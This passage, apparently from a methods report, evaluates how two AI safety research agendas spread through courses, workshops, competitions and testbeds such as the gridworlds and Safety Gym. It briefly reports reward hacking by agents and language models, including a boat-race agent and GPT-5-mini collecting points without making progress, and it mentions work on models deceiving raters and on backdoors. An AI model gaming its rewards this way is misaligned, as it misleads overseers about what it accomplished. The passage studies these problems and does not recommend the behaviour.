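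Reward hacking and scalable oversight each appear in five of the seven courses. However, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" are not core readings in the 2021 curriculum, and neither paper is on Barak's or Henderson's list. The other four courses are coded only by topic. Teachers can cover both topics using newer papers, so an evaluator who searched only for the two papers' titles would miss nearly all of this teaching.

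These courses do use other agendas. The 2021 curriculum assigned two sections of a 2019 agenda on cooperation between AI systems. Henderson's list includes a 2018 "research direction" on learning rewards from people, a 2023 paper on open problems with human feedback, and the review of interpretability by Sharkey and colleagues. An agenda on one subject fits into a week on that subject, which may be why the courses included these agendas and not the broader ones.

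Side effects and safe exploration are the two problems with no entry in any column, though some readings relate to them. Barak lists "Inverse Reward Design", whose method is partly meant to reduce side effects. Henderson lists work on safety filters, which override an action that might lead to disaster.

A reading list may leave out a problem because its compiler believes the problem is already getting attention. The Future of Life Institute's *Introductory resources on AI safety research* left out safe exploration and distributional shift because its compiler considered them less neglected, and it referred readers to "Concrete Problems" for them. Evaluators should therefore look for a stated reason before coding a missing topic as dropped.

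Some courses outside the sample do use the agendas. Dan Hendrycks's introductory course requires his own 2021 agenda in its first week and offers the 2016 agenda and two papers on side effects as optional reading. Results should list an author's own course separately, as with self-citations. *Alignment and Safety*, a paper list for a 2025 course, includes both agendas under "Courses, Surveys and Books", so they serve as background rather than as the source of a weekly topic.

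An agenda's authors also reach students through guest lectures. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the 2021 agenda, spoke at Harvard, Stanford and Princeton in 2025, on attacks against AI systems or on evaluation. These invitations are weak evidence of the agenda's influence, because he was already a leading specialist in such attacks before 2021. Stanford also invited Deborah Raji, who wrote the critique of the 2016 agenda with Roel Dobbe. According to *Your AI safety focus is downstream of your AGI timeline*, a blog post by someone following the Stanford course, the first reading was a paper Dobbe co-wrote. Stanford's students may therefore know the criticism of the 2016 agenda better than the agenda itself.

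Students' blog posts are useful because course pages often leave gaps. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, three students in Barak's class, wrote up its first-week readings. A BlueDot participant recorded what the 2025 course covered under each heading on a page titled *Technical AI Safety*.

### One curriculum from 2021 to 2026

BlueDot's course has the best-documented history of the seven. The table starts with the first changes after November 2021.

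| Version | Came in or grew | Went out or shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Interpretability got a week to itself | Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of AI agents, shared a week with governance and careers |
| March 2024 | AI control, meaning safeguards that should work even if a model is hostile, joined the governance session | Agent foundations had no session |
| June 2024 | New session on robustness, control and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | The separate introductory week on machine learning |
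| 2026 | A unit on evaluations, and a topic on choosing training data | Scalable oversight no longer had its own session |

In the late-2022 version, Ngo listed the 2021 agenda as a 50-minute further reading. If participants then were like those of March 2024, few opened it.

The session on scalable oversight was renamed twice between 2021 and 2024. It was called "Decomposing tasks for outer alignment" in 2021 and "Decomposing tasks for better supervision" in late 2022. By March 2024, the *Template Session Plans* (2024) for course facilitators called it "Scalable oversight". A keyword search for that term would make the problem appear new to the course in 2024, although the course had covered it from the start.

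BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) gives several reasons for the new session. Robustness and unlearning were active areas of research, participants had asked about them, and AI control was out of place in the governance week. There was also a scheduling reason, since the course had seven sessions and most of BlueDot's other courses had eight. The organisers did not name any research agenda, so someone comparing the two versions of the course could be wrong to credit the new session to the robustness heading of the 2021 agenda.

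The AI Alignment course dropped agent foundations for different reasons. In *What we didn't cover in our October 2024 AI Alignment course*, Jones (2024) wrote that an eight-week course can't cover everything and that this one had mostly covered empirical research on the kinds of systems people build today. The post briefly introduced agent foundations and gave pointers for further study. The topic's removal therefore shows that the organisers gave it lower priority for beginners, not that research on it had stopped.

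Other courses change quickly too. Stanford's 2024 course had two lectures on interpretability, while the 2025 version had one and added a session on AI and mental health. Between spring and summer 2026, MAIA replaced "alignment auditing" with "evaluation awareness" and "detecting deceptive AI" in its description of one week. These may be changes in content or only in labels, and telling which requires checking the readings.

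### Copies and borrowed readings

The most serious mistake in counting syllabi is to treat copies as independent choices. TAISI, a Toronto group, says its fellowship curriculum is "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's. TAISI's fifth week covers robustness, unlearning and control, so the curriculum must come from BlueDot's June 2024 version or a later one. An evaluator who counted both courses would mistake one decision by BlueDot for agreement between two groups about what matters.

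Copied reading lists can also preserve old choices. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List* credits its readings entirely to the Cambridge programme. It requires an essay called "Three Impacts of Machine Intelligence", which Ngo's late-2022 version offers only as further reading. Either the person who adapted the list made the essay required, or they copied an earlier version that already required it.

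Not every copy comes with a label. MAIA's group has the name that BlueDot's course used to have, and it covers many of the same subjects in a similar order. That is grounds for comparing the readings. A simple measure of overlap between two lists A and B is

J = (readings in both lists) / (different readings in the two lists together)

If two courses each assign 30 readings and share 24, they assign 36 different readings between them, so their Jaccard index (J) is 24/36, or 0.67. Two teachers who chose independently would rarely agree this much, although some overlap is normal because everyone assigns the same few classics. To set a threshold for treating two lists as related, the evaluator can first calculate J for pairs of courses with no known connection.

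Suppose 8 of the 12 courses in a sample teach scalable oversight, but 6 of those 8 use BlueDot's reading list. Counting every course gives 67%, while counting the six as one choice gives 3 out of 7, or 43%. The second figure is the better estimate of how widely teachers favour the problem. An estimate of how many students encountered it should count all six courses, because each has its own students.

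University teachers borrow from one another, and many AI safety courses draw on the same online forum. Before the Harvard course, Barak asked for ideas there in a post titled *Call for suggestions*. One reply recommended the scenario "AI 2027" and a paper on the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Both were among the first week's readings, according to Chooi and colleagues, though Barak may well have chosen them anyway, since they were widely discussed that year.

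More universities may copy Harvard's AI safety course. Roy Rinberg, its head teaching assistant, described how the course worked in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. In the comments, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving invited other universities to run a version and said help with administrative costs might be available. If several accept, a funder will have spread one teacher's choice of topics, and a simple count of syllabi will make this look like growing agreement.

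### Weighting by enrolment

Counting courses gives a class of 15 students as much weight as one of 1,500. Weighting each course by its enrolment corrects this, though enrolment figures can be uncertain. Rinberg put Harvard's class at about 70 students, while Harvard's official evaluation (2025) gives 65.

One 2021 cohort of AGI Safety Fundamentals had around 150 participants, and the Harvard course had 65. AGI Safety Fundamentals dedicated a week to scalable oversight but none to robustness to attackers, while the Harvard course did the reverse. The two problems get equal coverage if we count courses, but scalable oversight leads by about 150 to 65 if we count enrolled students.

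The 2021 cohort's lead over Harvard in enrolment can disappear once dropouts are excluded. Jones estimated that 44% of participants attended the final discussion session of BlueDot's March 2023 course. If the 2021 cohort shrank as much, about 66 people would have remained at the end, almost the same as Harvard's enrolment. More would have attended the earlier week on scalable oversight. The best weight is therefore attendance in the week that covered the problem, if organisers will share it.

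### Larger studies and missing syllabi

The seven courses are all easy to find online. To estimate how common a topic is, researchers need to list institutions before looking at any syllabi.

Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025) show how to survey syllabi in *AI Ethics Education in India*. They collected 3,395 computing syllabi from the top 100 engineering institutions in India's national ranking, every one they could find on official sites or lecturers' own pages. Two researchers reviewed the syllabi and cross-checked each other's work. They also read the stated learning outcomes for ethical themes, so a course could count without having "ethics" in its title.

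Only 75 syllabi, or 2.2% of the full collection, had substantive AI ethics content. Of those 75, 60% gave it a single session and 7% were entirely about it. AI safety and robustness appeared in 12 of the 75 (16%), or about 0.4% of the full collection. An agenda study should likewise record the number of sessions, because a yes-or-no code would give a single lecture the same weight as a whole course.

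The 75 syllabi covering AI ethics came from 22 universities, so the topic appeared in about 2% of courses but at roughly a fifth of the institutions on the starting list. Many of the 3,395 courses had no particular reason to cover it. The share of AI courses that cover a listed AI safety problem would be more informative than the share of all computing courses.

Mittal and colleagues warn that they probably oversampled teachers comfortable publishing their materials. The same bias affects any study of AI safety courses, and it may be stronger there because organisers who want others to copy a course have good reason to put everything online. Writing to a random sample of departments without a public syllabus would show how much the bias matters.

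Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) surveyed AI safety curricula around the world for *Beyond Prompting* and found relatively few courses in Japan that taught students both to use AI and to evaluate its safety systematically. They then ran a seven-week course that taught both. The survey is useful for finding gaps in curricula, but measuring a research agenda's influence would also require the criteria for choosing courses and the codes assigned to each one.

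An evaluator could check assigned titles on a much larger scale with Open Syllabus, a nonprofit archive of college syllabi, and compare both agendas with other papers of the same age. But counting titles would miss courses that teach reward hacking from newer papers, and an archive of college syllabi will not include courses like BlueDot's and TAISI's.

Old lists can also inflate the count. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours still hosts Leike's *AI safety syllabus*, with links to newer courses and a note that the field has progressed substantially since then. The syllabus is evidence only of what people recommended when it came out. The date of the newest reading gives a rough idea of how current a list is. Henderson's list for 26 February 2025 included the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, so some courses take up new agendas within weeks.

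### What students did next

BlueDot reports on its course page that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, and that "100s" of them now work on making AI go well. Taken literally, that is under 10%. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of BlueDot's website, 25% of graduates report "impactful roles" within six months. Both figures could be true if the second covers only people who finished a course and answered a survey. Neither shows which problems the graduates work on, or how many were already heading for such jobs.

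Student projects are more useful because an evaluator can code them by topic. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 50% of participants in the June 2024 run of BlueDot's course completed a project, up from 36% in March. The share of completed projects rated high-quality rose from 42% to 56%, so about 28% of participants produced a high-quality project, compared with about 15% in March. The next step would be to match the projects to the codebook and check whether topics with their own session attracted more projects.

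Harvard's students produced about 23 final projects. Rinberg wrote a long list of suggestions, but only about five projects came from it, and students tended to prefer "flashy" topics from the lectures. One group, listed in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), studied how a model can pick up another model's hidden traits from seemingly unrelated data. A striking recent result may influence newcomers more than a published list of problems, even when the teaching staff recommend the list.

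There is little evidence of longer-term effects. Tan and colleagues report that one project from their course became a peer-reviewed workshop paper. A software engineer wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the unit on interpretability changed what they were working on, but people whose plans didn't change are less likely to write about it. In an anonymous survey at Harvard, some students said the course had confirmed their existing interests rather than redirected them.

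Harvard's admissions records could support a better test. The course received 274 expressions of interest for about 70 places, so some 200 people considered it but didn't take it. An evaluator could compare what the two groups publish over the next few years, much as grant studies compare winners with rejected applicants. The staff selected students partly on their score in a preliminary assignment, so those who got in were probably already stronger. Comparing only people with similar scores and backgrounds would reduce this problem, if Harvard agreed to share the records and the applicants consented.

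## Workshops, competitions and testbeds

A student who picks a problem from an agenda has to design an experiment, find people to read the result and compare it with earlier work. Workshops, competitions and testbeds make these tasks easier. A workshop at a conference invites short papers on a theme. A competition sets a task, a scoring rule and usually a prize. A testbed supplies code that anyone can use to test a method and compare its score with other people's.

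| Type | What to count | What to check later | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Submitted and accepted papers, coded by listed problem | Repeat editions, and whether new people organise them | Attendance |
| Competition | Valid entries and separate teams | Papers that use the task after the prize has gone | Registrations |
| Testbed | Papers that report new results on it | New results after its makers stop maintaining it | Citations and downloads |

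### Workshops

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the 2016 agenda, helped organise a workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Open Philanthropy, which funded the workshop, thought it had helped build the field but did not report how many submissions it received.

The workshop can't have been a response to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The conference ran from 19 to 24 June 2016 and the agenda came out on 21 June, so the organisers had chosen their theme and papers before most researchers could read it. The workshop and the agenda came from the same small circle. Workshops with the same title followed at another large conference that December and at ICML in 2017, and papers at those could have responded to the agenda.

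The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022 is easier to connect to an agenda. Its call for papers covered robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, the four headings of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", and Dan Hendrycks was one of the organisers. The workshop also offered awards for papers that analysed how their research bore on existential risk, which gave authors a financial reason to relabel finished work by adding such a discussion.

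For each edition, an evaluator should code the accepted papers by the listed problem they address and set aside any that an organiser or agenda author wrote or co-wrote. Submission counts need the same correction as citation counts because the conferences have grown. A workshop may stop because it failed or because its subject moved into the main conference, so the evaluator should check the main conference before recording a decline.

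### Competitions

The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge (2018) asked defenders to build a classifier that told birds from bicycles. Attackers could use any image that people agreed was clearly one or the other, whereas most earlier robustness research had let them make only tiny changes to an image. The classifier could decline to answer when unsure, but it could not make a confident mistake. The organisers started with a warm-up against fixed attacks and planned to open the contest for prizes once defences had passed it, so warm-up results and prize entries need separate counts. The organisers included Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 agenda, and Nicholas Carlini, later a co-author of the 2021 agenda.

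The BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 concerned goals that are hard to write down as a reward, which puts them close to scalable oversight. Entrants trained agents to do tasks in the video game Minecraft, such as finding a cave or building a village house. The organisers supplied no reward function, and people watched recordings and judged which agent had done better. Human judging suits such goals well, but it makes the benchmark expensive to reuse, because anyone who wants a comparable score has to recruit judges. A lack of new BASALT scores after 2022 would therefore be only weak evidence that interest had faded.

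The Inverse Scaling Prize (2022) offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, and awarded them to 11 tasks over two rounds. Researchers at Google then tried all 11 on a larger model and found that performance kept falling with size on only four. Their test is good evidence of use, since people who had not won the prize learned something by running the tasks.

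In some competitions, entrants submit only ideas. The AI Alignment Awards, on corrigibility (whether a system accepts correction) and goal misgeneralisation, received 118 submissions. Seven won between $5,000 and $16,000, and another five won $1,000 each. Writing an essay takes far less commitment than training a system, so the number of submissions is not comparable with the number of entries to BASALT.

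In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, announced SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. Three of its four categories were robustness, monitoring and alignment. An agenda author had again helped create demand that an evaluator might later record as outside interest.

Prize money also makes it hard to tell whether entrants cared about the problem. Comparing papers from before and after, as with grants, works here too. Teams that keep working on the task, without an organiser as co-author, are better evidence of lasting uptake than a large number of entries.

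### Eight problems on a grid

Testbeds last longer than most competitions, and their makers have to state exactly what counts as success. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which DeepMind researchers published in November 2017, turned eight safety problems into games on grids of at most ten by ten squares. It includes four of the five problems from 2016. The researchers considered the fifth, scalable oversight, important but left it out because they found it "more difficult to specify" as a gridworld.

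"AI Safety Gridworlds" directly credits the 2016 agenda, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", for one of its eight problems, side effects. It describes this problem as how to get agents to "minimize effects unrelated to their main objectives". It cites a 2014 review for safe exploration and a 2009 book for distributional shift. An evaluator can therefore trace the side-effects environment to the agenda with some confidence, but the paper gives less support for tracing the others.

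Scalable oversight had an early testbed elsewhere. On the day the agenda appeared, OpenAI announced that some of its problems were already "being integrated into OpenAI Gym", a collection of environments for reinforcement learning. The DeepMind researchers later noted that these tasks covered oversight and interruption only in the simple exercise of balancing a pole on a cart. OpenAI researchers had co-written the agenda, so OpenAI was putting its own researchers' work into practice.

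Each gridworld has a reward that the agent sees and a performance score that is hidden from it. In the side-effects game, a box blocks the way to the goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the scores for two routes. An agent that shoves the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, earns a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35. An agent that takes longer and pushes the box sideways gets 43 on both. In 2017, both learning algorithms that the DeepMind researchers tried shoved the box into the corner.

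Researchers still use the gridworlds nine years later, now to test language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted all nine environments to text, including the two for reward gaming, and gave them to four language models without telling them the aim of each game. In the boat race, the agent earns points for entering arrow tiles clockwise, while the hidden score measures progress around the track. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth on one arrow to collect points, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. The researchers also trained smaller models on some of the games by rewarding them directly, which widened the gap between the visible and hidden scores.

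A paper may use the gridworld testbed without studying the problem the evaluator is tracking. Çağatan and Zhao describe the whole suite as a way to study reward hacking. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* uses five of the games to test whether agents can infer unstated safety rules from experience, and adds five office-style versions, such as migrating a database. An evaluator who counted every gridworld paper as work on all eight problems would greatly overstate the uptake of some of them.

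High scores can mislead as well. In the game about interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached about the maximum hidden score because it mistook the tile that switches it off for an item to collect. All four models also did very well on the island game, which represents safe exploration, by keeping out of the water. But that test involved no training, so it doesn't show that they could learn a new task without falling in. Çağatan and Zhao also cut episodes from 100 steps to 50, so many of the scores can't be compared directly with those from 2017.

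### How safe exploration became a cost limit

For safe exploration, the 2016 agenda suggested a varied suite of environments with foreseeable catastrophes. The 2017 island game was a strict but tiny version in which the agent had to stay out of the water "even during learning". Both algorithms stepped into the water more than 100 times before they learned to reach the goal.

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, was much more ambitious. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei "propose to standardize constrained RL [reinforcement learning] as the main formalism for safe exploration". They acknowledged in OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), that researchers had not agreed on the right formalism. Amodei is also the first author of the 2016 agenda.

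A simulated robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding obstacles, whose positions change in every episode. There are 18 such environments, with three kinds of robot. The robot earns a reward rₜ at each step t for progress on its task. It also incurs a cost cₜ of 1 if it does something unsafe in that step, such as touching a fragile vase, and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is then

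maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

where E is the average over episodes and d is the cost limit. Ray and colleagues set d at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps.

OpenAI kept cost separate from reward because a fixed penalty is hard to choose. In its example, a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is too low, the car can earn more by driving recklessly. The designer can instead choose an acceptable collision rate and use a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

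Ray and colleagues recommended measuring the reward after training, the cost after training, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training. The table shows their averages for the 18 environments, scaled so that PPO, an ordinary algorithm, scores 1.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores costs) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
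| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The last method was Achiam's own, from a 2017 paper in which it had looked better than Lagrangian methods. In Safety Gym it mostly failed to stay within the limit. The test used only three runs per environment and settings tuned by hand, so the result was not conclusive. Still, researchers could now find out that a published method was worse than a simpler one, which had been difficult while every paper used its own environment.

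The formalism also changed the problem. The 2016 agenda had hoped for agents that could anticipate danger, but a limit of 25 in 1,000 steps allows the robot to do something unsafe 2.5% of the time. Training for the two simpler robots lasted 10 million steps, so a run could include 250,000 unsafe steps and still count as roughly satisfying the constraint throughout. The four-legged robot trained ten times as long, so its runs could include 2.5 million. Aray, who worked on Safety Gym, repeated a joke in a forum discussion that current methods learn not to run into a wall "by running into a wall millions of times". Ray and colleagues wrote, more formally, that standard methods of this kind have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

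Averaging also hides rare disasters. A robot that avoids the danger zone in 24 episodes but spends 625 steps there in the 25th has an average cost of exactly 25, so it passes. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) objected that a limit on average cost treats infrequent severe events like frequent mild ones. They proposed a measure based on the number of consecutive unsafe steps, which would distinguish 25 brief touches from one long violation. Ray and colleagues had noted that constraints could cover the worst outcomes instead of the average, but their benchmark doesn't do this.

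The benchmark also relies on someone having listed the dangers. Critics had argued that constraints only move the problem from writing a correct reward to writing a correct cost. Ray and colleagues replied that a system could learn the costs as well as the reward from human feedback, and that a rule such as not hitting people should carry over between tasks. That is a reasonable answer for constrained learning in general, but in Safety Gym the costs are given and correct, so a good score doesn't show what happens when the designer forgets one.

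An evaluator could easily miscode the vases as a test of side effects. They resemble the obstacle course suggested in the 2016 agenda for that problem, and the layout changes between episodes, as the agenda recommended. But where the benchmark scores contact with vases, it penalizes the robot for touching them, so the robot isn't avoiding them without being told to. The easier "goal" environments contain one vase that carries no penalty. Recording how often robots hit that vase would be a small test of side effects, but the benchmark doesn't score it.

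Finally, choosing one formalism put other approaches at a disadvantage. Ray and colleagues argued that defining safety as never entering a state the agent can't return from is flawed, because it would also forbid useful irreversible actions. They also rejected approaches that rely only on risk measures of a single reward. The agenda's section on safe exploration includes both ideas. A researcher who favoured either one could still use Safety Gym, but would have to compete on measurements designed for a different formalism.

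### What the successors kept

OpenAI later marked the Safety Gym code as an archive that would receive no updates, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The software that connected it to its physics simulator also lost support after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended the testbed at Peking University. They kept the three original robots, added new ones and made the software easier to install. This is some of the best evidence of sustained uptake that a testbed can provide, because the team included no author from the agenda and took on the work after the original organisers had stopped.

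What the successors measure is narrower, though.

| Source | What the agent has to do | What the main results score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 agenda | Explore without causing a catastrophe | No scores, only a suggested suite |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | Reach a goal without entering water, even while learning | Reward, and steps into water during training |
| Safety Gym | Earn reward within a cost limit | Final reward, final cost and cost rate in training |
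| Safety-Gymnasium | Earn reward within a cost limit | Reward and cost |

The main tables no longer report the cost rate during training, the measurement most directly about exploration. Ji and colleagues discuss how costs swing above and below the limit as agents learn, but they rank algorithms by reward and cost. Six of the 26 single-agent tasks in their main comparison limit how fast a simulated body moves. On these tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% and lost 45% of its reward. This is useful research on control, but staying below a speed limit is quite different from exploring an unfamiliar place safely.

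The report on another variant, *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, states the change explicitly. The framework can be used to study safe exploration during training, but the report says that this "lies outside the scope". A paper that runs the benchmark and cites Safety Gym could therefore look like work on safe exploration even though it does not study that question.

A citation count would miss this change. For each paper that uses one of these testbeds, the evaluator should record whether it reports costs throughout training or only for the finished agent. Papers that report costs only for the finished agent belong under constrained control and match safe exploration at most partially.

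### Telling use from citation

Many papers cite a testbed without running it. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey, calls Safety Gym one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits benchmarks with "massive contributions" to the field. Both statements are evidence of the testbed's reputation. The review also briefly describes the gridworlds as an agent moving among obstacles, but it doesn't mention hidden scores, which are the main idea of half the suite.

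A paper counts as using a testbed only if it reports a new result on it. *SafeDreamer* (2023) qualifies because it reports experiments on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks. It also rearranges the robot's cameras and changes how the system represents its surroundings, both of which other researchers had done before. Scores from papers with different set-ups may not be comparable, even when the tasks have the same name. *GUARD* (2023) belongs in a third group because it is a new benchmark that builds on Safety Gym.

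An evaluator can estimate a testbed's use by taking a random sample of citing papers, as with an agenda's citations, and checking their results sections for new scores. Citations alone will miss some users, especially those who cite only the testbed's successor, so it helps to search for task names too, such as "Safexp-PointGoal1-v0" in Safety Gym and "SafetyPointGoal1" in Safety-Gymnasium. The evaluator should group the results by year and mark when the original makers stopped maintaining the code.

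Use of the SafeLife testbed (2019) can show whether researchers are working on side effects, a less popular safety problem. SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules, and it measures how much an agent disturbs patterns unrelated to its task. *Measuring Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, a page from the machine learning tools company Weights & Biases, says that "reducing side effects is far from a solved problem" and suggests trying attainable utility preservation. Alexander Turner and colleagues tested that method in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), and their agents finished their tasks with less damage. One paper in which an outside team tests a method on SafeLife and reports whether it works is better evidence of work on side effects than dozens of citations in lists of benchmarks.

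### Are narrow testbeds worth having?

Researchers who build testbeds can accept most of these criticisms and still defend their work. Ray and colleagues pointed out that when papers use different environments and procedures, nobody can tell which methods are most promising. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) made the same case for robotics in *safe-control-gym*, since control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers had been working on similar problems with different tools. Their benchmark lets both groups run their methods on the same simulated systems with the same disturbances. Without a shared benchmark like this, both groups could publish for years without learning which approach was safer.

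This is a strong argument for building testbeds, and the failure of Achiam's own method in Safety Gym supports it. It is a weaker argument for treating a testbed's score as progress on the original problem. The DeepMind researchers warned that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove its absence. They wanted methods that carried over to other environments, and said that an agent tuned to their games would not count as progress.

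Testbeds also affect which problems look neglected. Safe exploration fits a simulator well, since the designer can define a collision and count it. Scalable oversight was harder to represent in a gridworld, and BASALT needed human judges to score something similar. If an evaluator relies on benchmark results, problems that are easy to score will appear to have attracted far more work than the others. Counts of testbed use are therefore safest for comparing one problem with itself over time, or two methods on the same task. Comparisons between listed problems also need the matched papers, including those that report no score.

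## Which listed problems drew sustained work

All five problems from the 2016 agenda drew years of work, though some drew far more than others. Much of the later work on two of them, scalable oversight and safe exploration, addresses a different question from the one in the agenda. The record for the 2021 agenda is patchier, partly because evaluators have measured less of it.

### The indicators side by side

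The table applies the default thresholds for "taken up" and "sustained" to whole headings, so a single suggested approach may have drawn less work than its heading's rating suggests. The second column gives the number of papers, out of 2,328, that the 2026 study of three machine learning conferences placed under each problem. The table has no citation column because the available counts cover only whole agendas. A dash means there is nothing to report for that indicator.

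| Listed problem | Conference safety papers | Later papers on the problem | Calls for proposals | Courses (of 7) | Workshops, competitions, testbeds | Verdict (confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects (2016) | No category | Each year from 2020 to 2023, then 2025 and 2026 | Similar words in the UK's 2025 call | 0 | Gridworlds, SafeLife | Sustained, but small (medium) |
| Reward hacking (2016) | No category | Examples from 2016 to 2026 | One version named in 2025 | 5 | Gridworlds | Sustained (medium) |
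| Scalable oversight (2016) | 164 | Several lines since 2018 | Named in 2025, within AI control | 5 | BASALT | Sustained, with a changed meaning (high) |
| Safe exploration (2016) | No category | Mostly learning under cost limits | Not named in 2025 | 0 | Gridworlds, Safety Gym and successors | Sustained in a narrower form (medium) |
| Distributional shift (2016) | No category | Large literature before and after 2016 | NSF in 2023, not named in 2025 | 3 | Gridworlds | Sustained (high) |
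| Rare events (2021) | No category | – | NSF in 2023, with about four awards | – | 2022 workshop | Some work (low) |
| Robustness to attackers (2021) | 298 | Thousands of papers, many from before 2021 | A whole cluster in 2025 | 5 | SafeBench | Sustained (high) |
| Anomaly detection (2021) | No exact category | Active before 2021 | NSF in 2023, with two awards | – | 2022 workshop | Probably sustained (medium) |
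| Backdoors (2021) | No category | Attacks and defences from several teams | Starred in 2025 | – | – | Taken up (medium) |
| Hazardous capabilities (2021) | 55 | Almost none in the early years | Related area in 2025 | – | – | Taken up (medium) |
| Honest outputs (2021) | No exact category | A new area in 2022 | Related areas in 2025 | – | – | Probably taken up (low) |
| Learning human values (2021) | No exact category | A handful of researchers in 2022 | Not named in 2025 | – | – | Some work (low) |
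| Value clarification (2021) | No category | None known in 2022 | Not named in 2025 | – | – | Possibly unworked (low) |
| Cyberdefence and better decisions (2021) | No category | – | Cybersecurity in one industry fund | – | 2022 workshop | No verdict |

No published study seems to have run the full matching procedure on either agenda, so "high" means that several indicators agree, not that someone has checked every paper.

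Many of the gaps come from the conference study's categories. The study divides safety research into 17 categories, and only scalable oversight shares its name with one of the five problems. A paper on safe exploration could be counted under alignment training, or as general capabilities research rather than safety. The study therefore can't show whether researchers neglected side effects or safe exploration.

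Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used categories closer to the 2016 list and got very different results. In their review of 383 papers, unsafe exploration was more common than adversarial attacks, whereas adversarial robustness is the third-largest category in the conference study. Their search may have favoured safe exploration because it looked for words beginning with "safe". But someone who saw only the conference figures might think that work on safe exploration had disappeared.

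### Side effects

Work on side effects began with impact measures, which are the basis of what the 2016 agenda called impact regularizers. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites examples from 2017 to 2020. Victoria Krakovna, first author of the 2018 paper, had given Amodei and colleagues feedback on their agenda.

Recent papers on AI agents give the impression that if researchers dropped any line of work from the 2016 agenda, it was impact measures. The newest work that *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* cites in its account of side effects dates from 2021. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) links agents that use software tools to the same literature by citing one paper from 2019 and one from 2021.

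Papers closer to planning and robotics have different citations. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) cites a 2021 paper on changing the environment so that an agent does less damage, and a 2023 paper on planning around side effects. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) cites a different team's work from 2022 and 2023, including a paper on "epistemic" side effects, meaning unwanted changes to what others know or believe. Counting Turner and colleagues' tests in SafeLife, three teams together published at least one paper a year from 2020 to 2023. If the titles accurately reflect the contents, the work under this heading meets the test for sustained work.

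The penalties themselves have a thinner record than the heading, but they didn't disappear. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and penalises only changes for the worse. *Calibrating Conservatism* adapts attainable utility preservation to language models. The original method needed the best achievable value of every action for each of a set of extra goals, which is hard to compute outside small simulated worlds. The new version accepts scores from any overseer, such as a smaller model:

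Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here qᵢ(s, a) is overseer i's score for action a in situation s, and a₀ is a cautious default. The agent chooses the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of the action's value. The method raises λ after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a safe one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a chosen limit.

Most of the other 2026 papers measure side effects without using an impact measure. Chen and colleagues found a high rate of harm, but every task in the benchmark came from a case where an agent had already caused harm, so the rate does not show how often agents do damage in everyday use. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 11 models made changes the user hadn't authorised in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. Its office tasks also contained deliberate traps, such as two emails with the same subject.

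### Reward hacking

In 2016, most work on reward hacking was theoretical, and Amodei and colleagues asked for experiments that would induce it. OpenAI reported an early example later that year. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats, without finishing the race. Dario Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's report, so it doesn't count as work by an outside team. The gridworlds followed in 2017, and in 2020 DeepMind researchers published a post on the problem under the name "specification gaming". *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a study of agents that exceed their instructions, cites this post, so the literatures on reward hacking and side effects have begun to overlap.

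Attention has also moved from scores that programmers write to judgements that people give. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that a system trained for human approval might learn to deceive. In 2025 Open Philanthropy asked for experiments on when models trick their human raters and how serious this is in practice. Çağatan and Zhao's 2026 tests used programmed scores again, but with language models as the players.

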